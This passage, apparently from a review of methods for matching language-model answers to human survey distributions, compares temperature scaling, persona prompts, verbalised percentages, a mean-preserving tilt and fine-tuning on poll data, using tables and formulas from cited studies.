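| Pavlovic and Poesio | GPT-3.5, ConvAbuse | 0.8 to 2 | 0.07 to 0.10 | Yes (at least 0.43) |

The last two baselines follow from the agreement rates. Equal shares for yes and no are 0.5 away from any unanimous judgement and at least 0.1 away from a divided judgement by five annotators.

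Comparing a fitted temperature only with T = 1 exaggerates the model's contribution. When the prompt named the group, fitting the temperature reduced GPT-4's distance from the survey results on OpinionQA by 0.283, from 0.507 to 0.224. Giving every option an equal share, without using the model, would have reduced it by 0.126. The other 0.157 depended on the model's information about which answers the group prefers. On the book ratings, equal shares would have reduced the distance more than the fitted temperature did.

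A short calculation shows when some temperature is sure to beat equal shares by total variation. Let K be the number of options, z_i the model's score for option i and z̄ its average score over all the options. When T is very high, the model's share for option i is approximately

$$q_i(T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_i - \bar z}{KT}$$

Let S be the set of popular options, meaning those that more than 1/K of people chose. Near equal shares, the total variation distance is the amount by which the model's shares for the popular options fall short of the human ones, so

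$$TV(T) \approx TV_{\text{uniform}} - \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{i \in S}(z_i - \bar z)$$

If the popular options have a higher average score than the options as a whole, the sum is positive and some finite temperature beats equal shares. (The argument assumes that no option has a human share of exactly 1/K.)

On the education item, the popular options are "a top priority" and "important, but not a top priority", because more than 25% of people chose each of them. The invented model passes the test even when its first two shares are swapped, which is why its best distance was 0.29 rather than the 0.38 for equal shares. A model fails if it favours moderate answers to a question on which the public is polarised, because the popular options are the two extremes. In the earlier example of such a model, no temperature did better than equal shares.

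For a global temperature, the same condition applies to the average over all questions, with each question's sum divided by its number of options. A model can therefore fail the condition on some questions and still gain overall, as long as it tends to favour answers that are popular in the group it has to match. Even then, the most it can gain beyond flattening is the uniform baseline, which is 0.486 on the GlobalOpinionQA questions but only 0.223 on the book ratings.

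## Does a better spread make a model a better stand-in for a population?

A model can match the percentages on every question in a survey and still be a poor stand-in for the people who answered it. The same differences between people affect many of their answers, so a person's view on taxes helps predict their view on school spending. Repeated samples from one model with one prompt differ only by chance. Raising the temperature adds more of this variation, which can correct the spread on a single question without reproducing who holds which view or which views go together.

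In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) describe the variation between runs of one model as noise around a fixed judgement, and the variation between people as reflecting real differences in how they interpret what they read.

### Variation within and between personas

Researchers often simulate a population by giving the model a different persona in each prompt. The variance of the answers then has two parts. If Y is the answer, coded as a number, and X is the persona,

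$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of all the simulated answers is the sum of two terms. The first is the average variance among repeated answers from the same persona, and the second is the variance of the personas' mean answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, use this law to explain why the predictions of conventional statistical models vary less than people's real answers. Such a model predicts the average answer for people with a given profile, which leaves out the first term. When a language model receives the same prompt every time, the second term is zero and all the variation is due to chance.

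Temperature adds chiefly to the first term. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to a question. A collapsed model gives "yes" 99% when the persona belongs to group A and 90% when it belongs to group B. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the variances are as follows:

| | People | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 4 | Model, T = 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
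| Group A, yes | 80% | 99% | 75.9% | 63.5% |
| Group B, yes | 40% | 90% | 63.4% | 56.6% |
| Variance within groups | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Variance between groups | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Total variance | 0.240 | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.240 |

At T = 8.3, the model has the right overall share of "yes" answers, 60%, and therefore the right total variance. But the simulated groups are only 7 points apart, compared with 40 for the real groups. As the temperature rises, the variance between the simulated groups first increases a little, because group B's share falls from 90% faster than group A's falls from 99%. The variance then falls towards zero as both shares approach 50%.

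Adjusting the temperature works much better when the model has put the groups on the correct sides but exaggerated the difference between them. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes, and the model gives 97% and 3%, a temperature of about 2.5 corrects both. The overall share of "yes" here is 50% at every temperature, so raising the temperature leaves the total variance unchanged and only moves some of it from between the groups to within them.

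### Correct percentages, wrong combinations

Suppose half the population wants more spending on schools and half wants higher taxes, and most people who want one also want the other. A model answers each question separately and says yes exactly half the time:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 25% |
| Yes to spending only | 10% | 25% |
| Yes to taxes only | 10% | 25% |
| No to both | 40% | 25% |

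The total variation distance is zero on each question, but 30% of the model's probability is on the wrong combinations of answers. The correlation between the two answers is 0.6 among people and 0 in the model. Changing the temperature can't create a correlation here, because the model draws each answer independently. A campaign that used the simulation to estimate the share of voters who would accept higher taxes to pay for schools would get 25% instead of 40%.

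Personas can restore some of the correlation. The covariance of two answers divides in the same way as the variance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2 \mid X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[Y_1 \mid X],\,E[Y_2 \mid X])$$

If the researcher asks each question in a separate request, the first term is zero and any correlation must come from differences between personas. For example, if two personas are equally common, and one says yes to each question 97% of the time and the other 3% of the time, the correlation between the answers is 0.88 at T = 1, 0.49 at T = 2 and 0.17 at T = 4. The share of "yes" on each question is 50% at all three temperatures, so a researcher who checked only the percentages could not choose between them.

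Putting the whole questionnaire into one request lets the first term differ from zero, because the model's later answers can depend on its earlier ones. A run that happens to begin with a conservative answer may continue with other answers typical of conservatives, so chance variation at the start produces something like a difference between people. Brousse and Radpour's description of noise around one judgement fits this case less well. Williams and colleagues, who sampled each answer independently, suggest this design as an alternative. It would still need checking against real respondents, since a run can be consistent without combining opinions as people do.

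### What real answers in the prompt add

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, built personas using data from a panel of 2,058 people who had completed questionnaires on personality, values and ways of thinking. Each prompt contained one person's answers to every item of one questionnaire, word for word, and the model had to complete a different questionnaire.

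On a six-item scale that measures how much people insist on the best option when choosing, Llama 3.1 70B without a persona gave answers with an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. The maximum for five options is 2.32. Adding a person's answers to a personality questionnaire to the prompt raised the model's entropy to 2.01 bits at the same temperature.

Without a persona, the model gave the midpoint 60% of the time, divided the rest between the two ends of the scale and never used the second or fourth option. Its answers still had a variance comparable to that of people's answers, because answers at the ends add a lot of variance, so measuring variance would not have exposed the problem. Raising the temperature would flatten the distribution and increase the share of the unused options, but they would remain the least likely ones at any finite temperature.

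A better spread still didn't make each persona resemble the person it was based on, as measured by this scale. Lee and Wang correlated each person's real score with the score of the persona built from that person's answers. The correlation averaged −0.02 over eight runs that each used a single questionnaire, and it was only 0.03 when the prompt contained answers to 14 questionnaires. Correlations were much higher for other traits. For example, the correlation for a conscientiousness scale was 0.82 with 14 questionnaires.

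Lee and Wang also tested temperature directly. For each of six pairs of questionnaires, they correlated people's scores on the first questionnaire with their real scores on the second, and then with the simulated ones. The table shows the average absolute gap between the two correlations. The default temperature was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.8 for the other two models.

| Model | Default T | Default + 0.2 | Default + 0.4 |
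|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The error rose at both steps for all three models. Each simulated correlation came from 40 respondents, which gives it a standard error of about 0.16 when the true correlation is near zero, so the exact figures are unreliable. The consistent increase is stronger evidence, although the three models share the same six pairs. Lee and Wang write that raising the temperature never produced an improvement comparable to that from conditioning, but their table for higher temperatures reports errors in correlations rather than entropies.

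One likely cause is dilution. The real scores on the first questionnaire don't change with temperature, but the simulated scores on the second become noisier. If pure noise with variance v is added to scores that had variance V, their correlation with anything else shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+v}}$$

Adding noise with half the original variance would lower a correlation of 0.40 to 0.33. This would increase the error where the simulated correlation was already too weak and shrink it where the correlation was too strong. Since Lee and Wang report absolute errors, we can't tell how much of the increase came from dilution.

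At the default temperatures, the models were fairly good at predicting which traits go together. The simulated correlations had the same sign as the human ones in 83% to 87% of 139 pairings. The match for individuals was much weaker, with an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.21 between a person's real and simulated scores. Lee and Wang didn't compare these results with a simpler statistical method, so it isn't clear how much a language model adds.

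### Better percentages without better correlations

OpinionGPT's answers to single questions were closer to the World Values Survey than answers from persona prompting. Williams and colleagues also asked whether either method reproduced the relationships between questions across ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives.

The researchers had sampled every answer independently, so they couldn't correlate the answers of individual respondents and used each group's mean answer instead. If groups with a high mean on one question also tend to have a high mean on another, the two questions are positively correlated. The researchers left out the 18 questions without ordered answers, and the remaining 175 form 15,225 pairs. The next table compares the models' correlations over all these pairs with those in the survey, first for single questions and then for averages over 12 topics. "Agreement"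 is the correlation between the two sets of correlations, and "error" is the root mean square difference between them.

| | Questions: agreement | Questions: error | Topics: agreement | Topics: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Survey means shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
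| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The method with the better percentages had lower agreement at both levels, though it had the smaller error on single questions. Both methods seem to have done badly. They beat shuffled data on most measures, but neither came close to the agreement between two halves of the real survey.

Too few samples can't explain the failure. Each mean is based on up to 500 answers, so nearly all the chance variation has averaged out, and resampling the answers barely changed the results. The errors are in the differences between the groups' mean answers, and changing the temperature adds no information about which way each group should lean. These correlations also cover only ten groups, some of which share members, and they describe differences between groups rather than how opinions combine within one person.

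### Samples whose spread hardly changed

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had four commercial models answer a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on artificial intelligence at work. Each prompt described one real respondent, including their country, job, education, finances and political interest, and contained all the questions. The answers formed three indices on a scale from 1 to 4: general attitudes, perceived effects on work, and views of specific uses such as monitoring staff. The main samples used T = 0.5, and three of the models also produced complete samples at 0.2 and 1.0. These are the standard deviations of the general index, which is about 0.58 among the real respondents:

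| Model | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.491 | 0.496 | 0.514 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.450 | 0.453 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.771 |

A fivefold increase in temperature left the spread almost unchanged, probably because most of the spread came from differences between the profiles. When D'Ecclesiis and colleagues matched respondents' simulated scores across two temperatures, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. If two runs for the same profile differ only by chance, the correlation is roughly the share of the variance that lies between profiles. For GPT-4.1 mini's general index, that share is about 90%.

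Real people with similar profiles disagree far more. The best conventional prediction method in the study, trained on other respondents' answers, explained about 27% of the variance in the general index from the same profile information. A better method might explain more, but 27% is far below the 90% for the simulated answers. At T = 0.5, GPT-4.1 mini's sample had 85% of the human standard deviation, but nearly all of its variation came from differences between profiles, whereas most of the real variation was among people with similar profiles.

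Averaging also hides the effect of temperature. The general index is the mean of five answers. If the random variation in each answer is independent, it adds only a fifth as much variance to the index as to a single answer. Averaging largely preserves real differences between people, because someone who is enthusiastic about AI tends to be so on all five questions.

In the same study, a model's spread was a poor guide to its quality as a stand-in. On the index of perceived effects, Grok's standard deviation was 97% of the human one, the closest of the four models, but its mean was 0.42 points too low and its Wasserstein distance from the survey was the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only 54% of the human spread but the smallest errors for individual respondents. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues didn't go above T = 1 and didn't rerun Claude, so their results provide little evidence about stronger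 flattening.

### When higher temperatures do add variety

In a word-association test, people see a cue such as "beach" and reply with the first word that comes to mind. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, put 490 cues to three open models 100 times each and counted the different first replies. They compared these with the replies of about 100 people per cue:

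| | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

People gave 38.4 different replies on average. At T = 2, Mistral's count came close to that, while Qwen's hardly changed. For "beach", 47% of people replied "sand", and Qwen produced "sand" in all 100 runs at T = 1.

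The difference depends on how concentrated the model's answers are before scaling. The next table shows what happens to the leading answer's share when there is only one alternative:

| Leading answer at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 75.9% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 84.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.9% |

If a model gives one of two answers 90% of the time at T = 1, it gives the other a quarter of the time at T = 2. If the starting figure is 99.99%, the other answer appears only about one time in a hundred at T = 2, which a small sample might easily miss.

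Brousse and Radpour's experiment seems to be of the latter kind. They had 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B read sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added, then rate the person's ability from 1 to 5. For the sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 in all 2,400 trials at T = 1. Brousse and Radpour then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences and describe the ratings as highly stable, without giving figures. The formula predicts this, since an alternative with a 0.1% share at T = 1 would have only about 3% at T = 2.

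Where raising the temperature added variety in the word-association test, the extra words were often not the ones people use. Rodriguez and colleagues scored each reply by how many standard deviations its popularity among people was above or below the average human reply to that cue. People's replies averaged 1.67. Between T = 1 and T = 2, Mistral's score fell from 1.50 to 0.63 and Llama's from 1.81 to 1.00. At T = 2, Mistral used more distinct words across all cues than people did (9,749 against 9,175), but a smaller share of its replies were common human ones. Qwen's score barely fell, from 2.56 to 2.47, because it kept giving the most popular reply.

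### Experiments with repeated decisions

The most favourable evidence for adjusting temperature comes from experiments on business decisions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 models the tasks from nine published experiments in which people ordered stock, set auction prices or forecast demand. The models often reproduced the effect each experiment was designed to detect, but the distributions of their decisions differed considerably from the human ones.

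For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the closer models, mismatched spread was the main error under most conditions. It made up more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments, while a wrong average contributed more in two. In one stock-ordering task, the models' orders clustered on a few values, while people's orders covered a wide range. Adjusting temperature together with cut-offs such as top-p and top-k substantially narrowed the gap, and some adjusted open models matched or beat commercial ones at their default settings. Zhang and colleagues credit the combination of settings, so the effect of temperature alone is uncertain. They also warn that high temperatures make extreme decisions more likely, which can greatly increase the distance.

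Temperature suits these experiments better than it suits an attitude survey, for several reasons. Participants made the same kind of decision many times, in one case on each of 25 simulated days. People changed their orders from day to day, so part of the human spread was variation within one person, which is the kind temperature adds. The model was also given each simulated participant's earlier decisions, so a chance difference on the second day could affect all the later ones. And an order can take many numerical values, so a small random change usually gives another plausible order, whereas the next option on a four-point attitude question may be a different opinion.

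Zhang and colleagues also used a different test of success. They judged the adjusted settings by the distribution of decisions, as researchers do when they compare a model's answers with the percentages on a survey question. A closer distribution of orders doesn't show that the cautious simulated buyers also make cautious forecasts, so their result is compatible with Lee and Wang's finding that higher temperatures made correlations worse.

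### When the percentages are enough

Many uses don't involve correlations. A researcher piloting a questionnaire or a voter wondering how close a ballot will be may need only the percentages. It doesn't matter to them whether the percentages come from a hundred simulated people or from a single distribution over the options, and a temperature that brings the percentages closer to the public's is an improvement for them.

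D'Ecclesiis and colleagues defend this view in general terms. They argue that a simulated sample need only be valid for its intended use, and they refuse to combine different kinds of accuracy into one score. Filling in a missing answer requires accuracy about individuals, estimating how divided the public is requires the right distribution of answers, and studying who holds an opinion requires the right relationships between answers and personal characteristics.

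The reply also applies to percentages for separate groups. If a researcher needs only the share of Republicans and the share of Democrats who support a measure, each is a single-question distribution, and temperature can improve it when the model leans the right way for that group. Problems arise when someone treats the answers as records of individual people, for example by counting how many supporters of one policy oppose another. A file of simulated answers has the same rows and columns as a real survey, so another researcher could run that analysis even if the temperature had been fitted only to percentages.

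## What matches human opinion better than a single temperature?

Asking a chat model to write out a percentage for each option usually gets closer to a survey result than fitting a temperature to its option probabilities. Training a model on survey results can correct more of the distribution's shape, but it requires the model's weights and a large collection of questions with known survey results. If the model's mean is already right, a small addition to the temperature formula may be enough.

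### Correcting the spread without moving the mean

Flattening the answers to an ordered question pulls their mean towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues cancel this drift by multiplying each flattened share by a factor that depends on the option's place on the scale. If q_i is the model's share for option i at T = 1 and r_i is the option's scale value, the corrected share is

$$q_i(T,\theta) = \frac{q_i^{1/T}\, e^{\theta r_i}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}\, e^{\theta r_j}}$$

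The temperature controls the spread, as before. The number θ (theta) tilts the result: a positive value moves probability towards the high end of the scale, and a negative value moves it towards the low end. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the mean of the model's answers at T = 1.
2. Raise each share to the power 1/T.
3. Choose a trial value of θ, multiply each result by e to the power θr_i, and rescale so that the shares add up to one.
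4. Compare the new mean with the original. If it is too high, lower θ; if it is too low, raise θ. Repeat until the two means agree.

The search always finds the one value of θ that restores the original mean, because the mean rises as θ increases (its slope equals the variance of the corrected distribution, which is positive). Of all the distributions with that mean, the corrected distribution is the closest to the flattened one by KL divergence.

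Suppose people's answers split 25%, 50%, 18% and 7% across four ordered options, scored 1 to 4, and a model assigns those options 2%, 90%, 7% and 1%. Both distributions have a mean of 2.07.

| | People | Model, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 3, θ = −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 25% | 2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Second option | 50% | 90% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Third option | 18% | 7% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
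| Fourth option | 7% | 1% | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

No temperature on its own gets closer than 0.10 to the human distribution. The tilt halves that distance and puts the first option ahead of the third, which temperature could never do. But the tilt reversed that pair only because of their positions on the scale. It uses no information about which option people prefer, so on another question it could reverse a correct order.

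Abels and colleagues tested the correction on World Values Survey questions. For each question, they fitted T to all the others, so its own answers didn't influence its correction. The variance of the corrected answers came much closer to the variance among people. However, eight of the questions ask about confidence in institutions such as the police, the courts and parliament, so whenever one of these was held out, seven similar questions remained in the fitting set. A distribution can also have the right mean and variance but the wrong shares for individual answers.

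The correction holds the mean fixed, so it cannot fix a wrong mean and can match human answers less well than ordinary flattening does. The invented education model from earlier, with 97% on "a top priority", has a mean of 1.036. Every other answer is at least one point higher on the scale, so with that mean fixed, the other three options can receive at most 3.6% in total at any temperature. People gave those options 46%. The total variation distance stays at about 0.43, whereas ordinary flattening brought it down to 0.12. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one end of a scale, the answers need the drift in the mean that the correction removes. Abels and colleagues deal with the mean first, by building personas from real respondents' answers to ten questions about values, and then correct the spread.

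The method also assumes that the options lie on a scale. A list of political parties has no mean, and numbering the parties differently would produce different corrected shares. The calculation takes almost no compute, but it requires survey answers for fitting T and option probabilities, which many commercial interfaces no longer report.

### Asking for the percentages

A model can also write out the percentages as text, which is called a verbalised distribution. These percentages can rank the options differently from the model's letter probabilities. In a related method, Meister and colleagues had models write 30 letters in a row in one reply, each standing for one simulated answer. Each letter can depend on the ones before it, which isn't possible when each answer comes from a separate request.

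These are the average total variation distances on their benchmark, with the results for fitted temperatures alongside:

| Model | Percentages | Sequence of 30 letters | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.296 |

Every model beat the uniform baseline of 0.363 with both written methods, but the advantage over temperature varies. For GPT-3.5 the difference is within the margin of error, while for GPT-4 the written percentages are closer to human answers by 0.044. Llama's fitted temperature did worse than the uniform baseline, so that baseline is the fairer comparison for its written-method score of 0.244. Temperature also had the advantage of being fitted to human answers, while the percentages were not.

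Sequences matched human answers about as well as a fitted temperature did for GPT-4, and slightly less well for GPT-3.5. Part of the difference between the sequences and human answers may be due to chance, as with any sample of 30 answers.

In practice, it makes sense to ask the model for percentages more than once. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes requesting them three times, discarding invalid replies, rescaling any set that doesn't add up to 100%, and taking the average. The sampling temperature still affects which digits the model writes, but it no longer determines the spread of the answers.

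*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) illustrates this with a travel-preference task that required spreading probability over some 300 airports. Requests for a single destination produced nearly the same answer every time, at both T = 0.2 and T = 1. One request for a whole distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations at the same temperatures, with an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to about 16 equally likely destinations. The study compares the two methods only with each other, so it is evidence that asking for a distribution increases spread, but not that it improves accuracy.

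### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the two written methods the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measure how much farther, as a percentage, the sequence is from people's answers than the stated percentages are. The gap ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus.

The gap is wider when each answer comes from a separate request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to draw from a distribution with 70% on A and 30% on B. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for the distribution instead, it gave the right percentages, but this took little more than copying them from the prompt.

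Jang and colleagues' test on opinions is more informative. For each of 100 OpinionQA questions, they asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 different personas and pooled the replies. The average total variation distance from the survey was 0.46. A single request for the population's percentages, with no personas, reduced it to 0.22. Part of the problem was that each persona's answers varied too little. When the same persona was asked the same question 50 times, the answer never changed for 57% of the pairs of persona and question. Asking for percentages still did better when the personas copied the demographic profiles of people who had answered each question.

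They also calculated how much temperature a correction would take. On some of the stated distributions, the log-odds between GPT-4o's top two answers exceeded 14. Turning log-odds of 14 into a 70–30 split requires

$$T = \frac{14}{\log(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5$$

and the interface accepts no more than 2.

Researchers who need individual answers can prompt the model for the distribution and then sample from it with a random-number generator. If the model outputs 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% for four options, the program draws a number between 0 and 100 and returns the first option if the number is below 55, the second if it is between 55 and 85, and so on. The simulated shares then differ from the model's percentages only by chance. Meister and colleagues recommend a separate sampler for models with a large knowledge-to-simulation gap. However, the draws for different questions are independent, so the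 combinations of answers are no more realistic than those from a raised temperature.

Some simulations need the model itself to answer for each persona, for example when the answer is part of a longer conversation. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the question's wording and the order of the options from call to call, which reduced the distance by 21%. Part of the added variety presumably comes from the model's sensitivity to wording and order rather than from differences of opinion.

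Stated percentages seem to match human opinion better than sampled answers mainly in chat models. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they described the distribution than when they were sampled repeatedly. Models trained on records of human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for sampled answers and last for described distributions.

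### Objections to stated percentages

A model's stated percentages can differ from its answers. Liu and colleagues compared the two on World Values Survey questions, with three open models answering as members of a given country. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one whose letter had the highest probability. They object that in such cases a score based on the percentages describes a distribution the model wouldn't produce when it answers.

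Their remedy is a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the stated percentages, with the weight chosen so that the model's own top answer usually stays on top. If the letter probabilities are 95% and 5% and the stated percentages are 45% and 55%, giving the letter probabilities a weight of just over 10% restores the first option's lead. Across three datasets and six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average agreement between the leading options rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

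How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone auditing the views an assistant expresses to users needs to know what it would answer, and stated percentages could mislead them. A researcher estimating public opinion has no reason to accept a larger distance from human answers for the sake of consistency. On the World Values Survey questions, letter probabilities and stated percentages were about equally accurate at identifying the most popular answer, so the percentages do better because of how they are spread across the options.

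The percentages that models state are slightly too even. The average normalised entropy of people's answers was 0.77, against 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities. Applying a temperature below 1 to the stated percentages, as if they were model shares, might bring them closer to people's answers. Their evenness can also make a model appear to understand a population. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo 3.1 32B's percentages among 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly across the options on these questions.

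People can also guess the percentages that models are asked to state. Meister and colleagues asked crowdworkers to estimate how various groups had answered the OpinionQA and book questions. The average of their estimates was 0.250 from the true distributions, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. The researchers point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about one another, and the models did little better.

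Models' guesses about groups tend towards stereotypes. When the prompt named only the group, they gave simulated Democrats a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33% among real Democrats in the study. Adding the group's answers about similar books to the prompt reduced the error considerably, but that requires survey data.

### Why training can reorder the options

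Training on human shares uses the cross-entropy loss. For one question with human shares h_i and model shares q_i, it is

$$L = -\sum_i h_i \log q_i$$

Like KL divergence, this loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. Its slope with respect to the score z_i of option i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - h_i$$

Each training step moves each option's score in the direction that reduces the loss, up if the model's share for that option is too low and down if it is too high. Fitting a temperature can use the same loss, but it divides every score by the same number, so it cannot correct each option separately.

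If the education model's first two shares were exchanged, "a top priority" would have 2.5% and "important, but not a top priority" would have 97%, compared with human shares of 53.8% and 34.0%. The slopes would be −0.51 for the first option and +0.63 for the second, so training would raise the first score and lower the second. After enough training steps, the first option would overtake the second.

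The model has to be trained on the share of people who chose each answer, because a model trained only on the most popular answer would learn to put all its probability there. Training affects the model's scores for the answers indirectly, by changing the network's weights. For a question outside the training data, the model has no human shares to learn from, so its ranking of the answers improves only if patterns learned from other questions also apply to it.

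### Training on survey results

The patterns carry over to new questions, at least in part. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on OpinionQA with this loss. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones, compared with 0.17 for a global temperature and 0.11 for per-question temperatures.

Jo split the questions at random, so close variants could appear in both the training and test sets. A second experiment, with more Pew data, was stricter because the model was trained on one subject, such as religion or the environment, and tested on others. The distance fell for all but one combination of subjects. It fell most when the subjects were related, such as training on politics and testing on trust in institutions.

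Training on OpinionQA had side effects that were hard to predict. The model got fewer answers right on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and spread its probability more evenly over the options. Jo suspects that training on option letters for opinion questions disrupted how the model handles letters in general. Its free-form replies didn't noticeably change.

Training on data from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most common replies to prompts such as "name something people read", had nearly the opposite effect. The model's MMLU score improved, but its jokes lost their punchlines and it stopped partway through about a third of its short stories. Larger models may be more robust than this very small one.

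Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used far more data. Their training set has 3,229 questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA doesn't include, with the answers of 22 groups to each, or about 70,000 distributions. They trained four base models and tested them on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The figures are average Wasserstein distances, and "best prompt" is the lowest distance for the untrained model across four styles of prompt:

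| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

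The last row compares the survey with random resamples of its own respondents, which is about as close as any prediction could get. Training reduced the distance by roughly a third to two-fifths on both surveys. Before training, the smaller models had barely beaten equal shares.

A model could achieve some of this by learning about American opinion in general, so Suh and colleagues checked whether the predictions depended on the group named in the prompt. Groups of people with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained model's predictions followed this pattern, even for levels of education missing from the training data, while the untrained model's didn't. For groups missing from the training data, training closed about 43% of the gap between the untrained model and the resampled respondents, nearly as much as for groups in the data.

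More training data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B to a distance of 0.07, still more than twice that of the resampled respondents. They compared training against prompting and against an ensemble of models, but not against a fitted temperature, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from spreading probability better across the answers and how much from ranking the answers better. All the data comes from the United States, and a model trained on old polls can't reflect later changes in opinion.

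### Training on many kinds of variation

Training can also teach a model to spread its answers in general, not just on one family of surveys. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, assembled more than 90 tasks whose answers vary, including survey responses, personal preferences and draws from random distributions. Each training text describes a task, then gives a series of inputs and answers in random order, and the loss is computed only on the answers.

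Here the model is trained on individual answers instead of percentages, but the effect is much the same. If 54% of the answers in a given situation are A and nothing in the text indicates which ones, the model minimizes its average loss by giving A a probability of 54%.

GlobalOpinionQA was not part of the training data. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences from its human answers (the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used), all at T = 1:

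| Model family | Spectrum Tuning | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.163 |

Most of the improvement over the chat model comes from using the base model instead. Spectrum Tuning adds a little for two of the three families. Across seven datasets and three families, it was better than the base model in 10 comparisons, equal in 10 and worse in one. It has a clearer advantage in producing valid answers, on which the tuned models put over 90% of their probability, compared with about half for the base models. The divergences don't reflect this difference because Sorensen and colleagues rescaled the valid answers' probabilities before comparing them.

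The survey comparison tests the tuned models against chat models at T = 1, but not against a fitted temperature, which would have been a harder baseline to beat. Sorensen and colleagues did vary the temperature from 0.5 to 10 in a separate test that counted how many different valid answers a model could produce, and the tuned models kept their lead.

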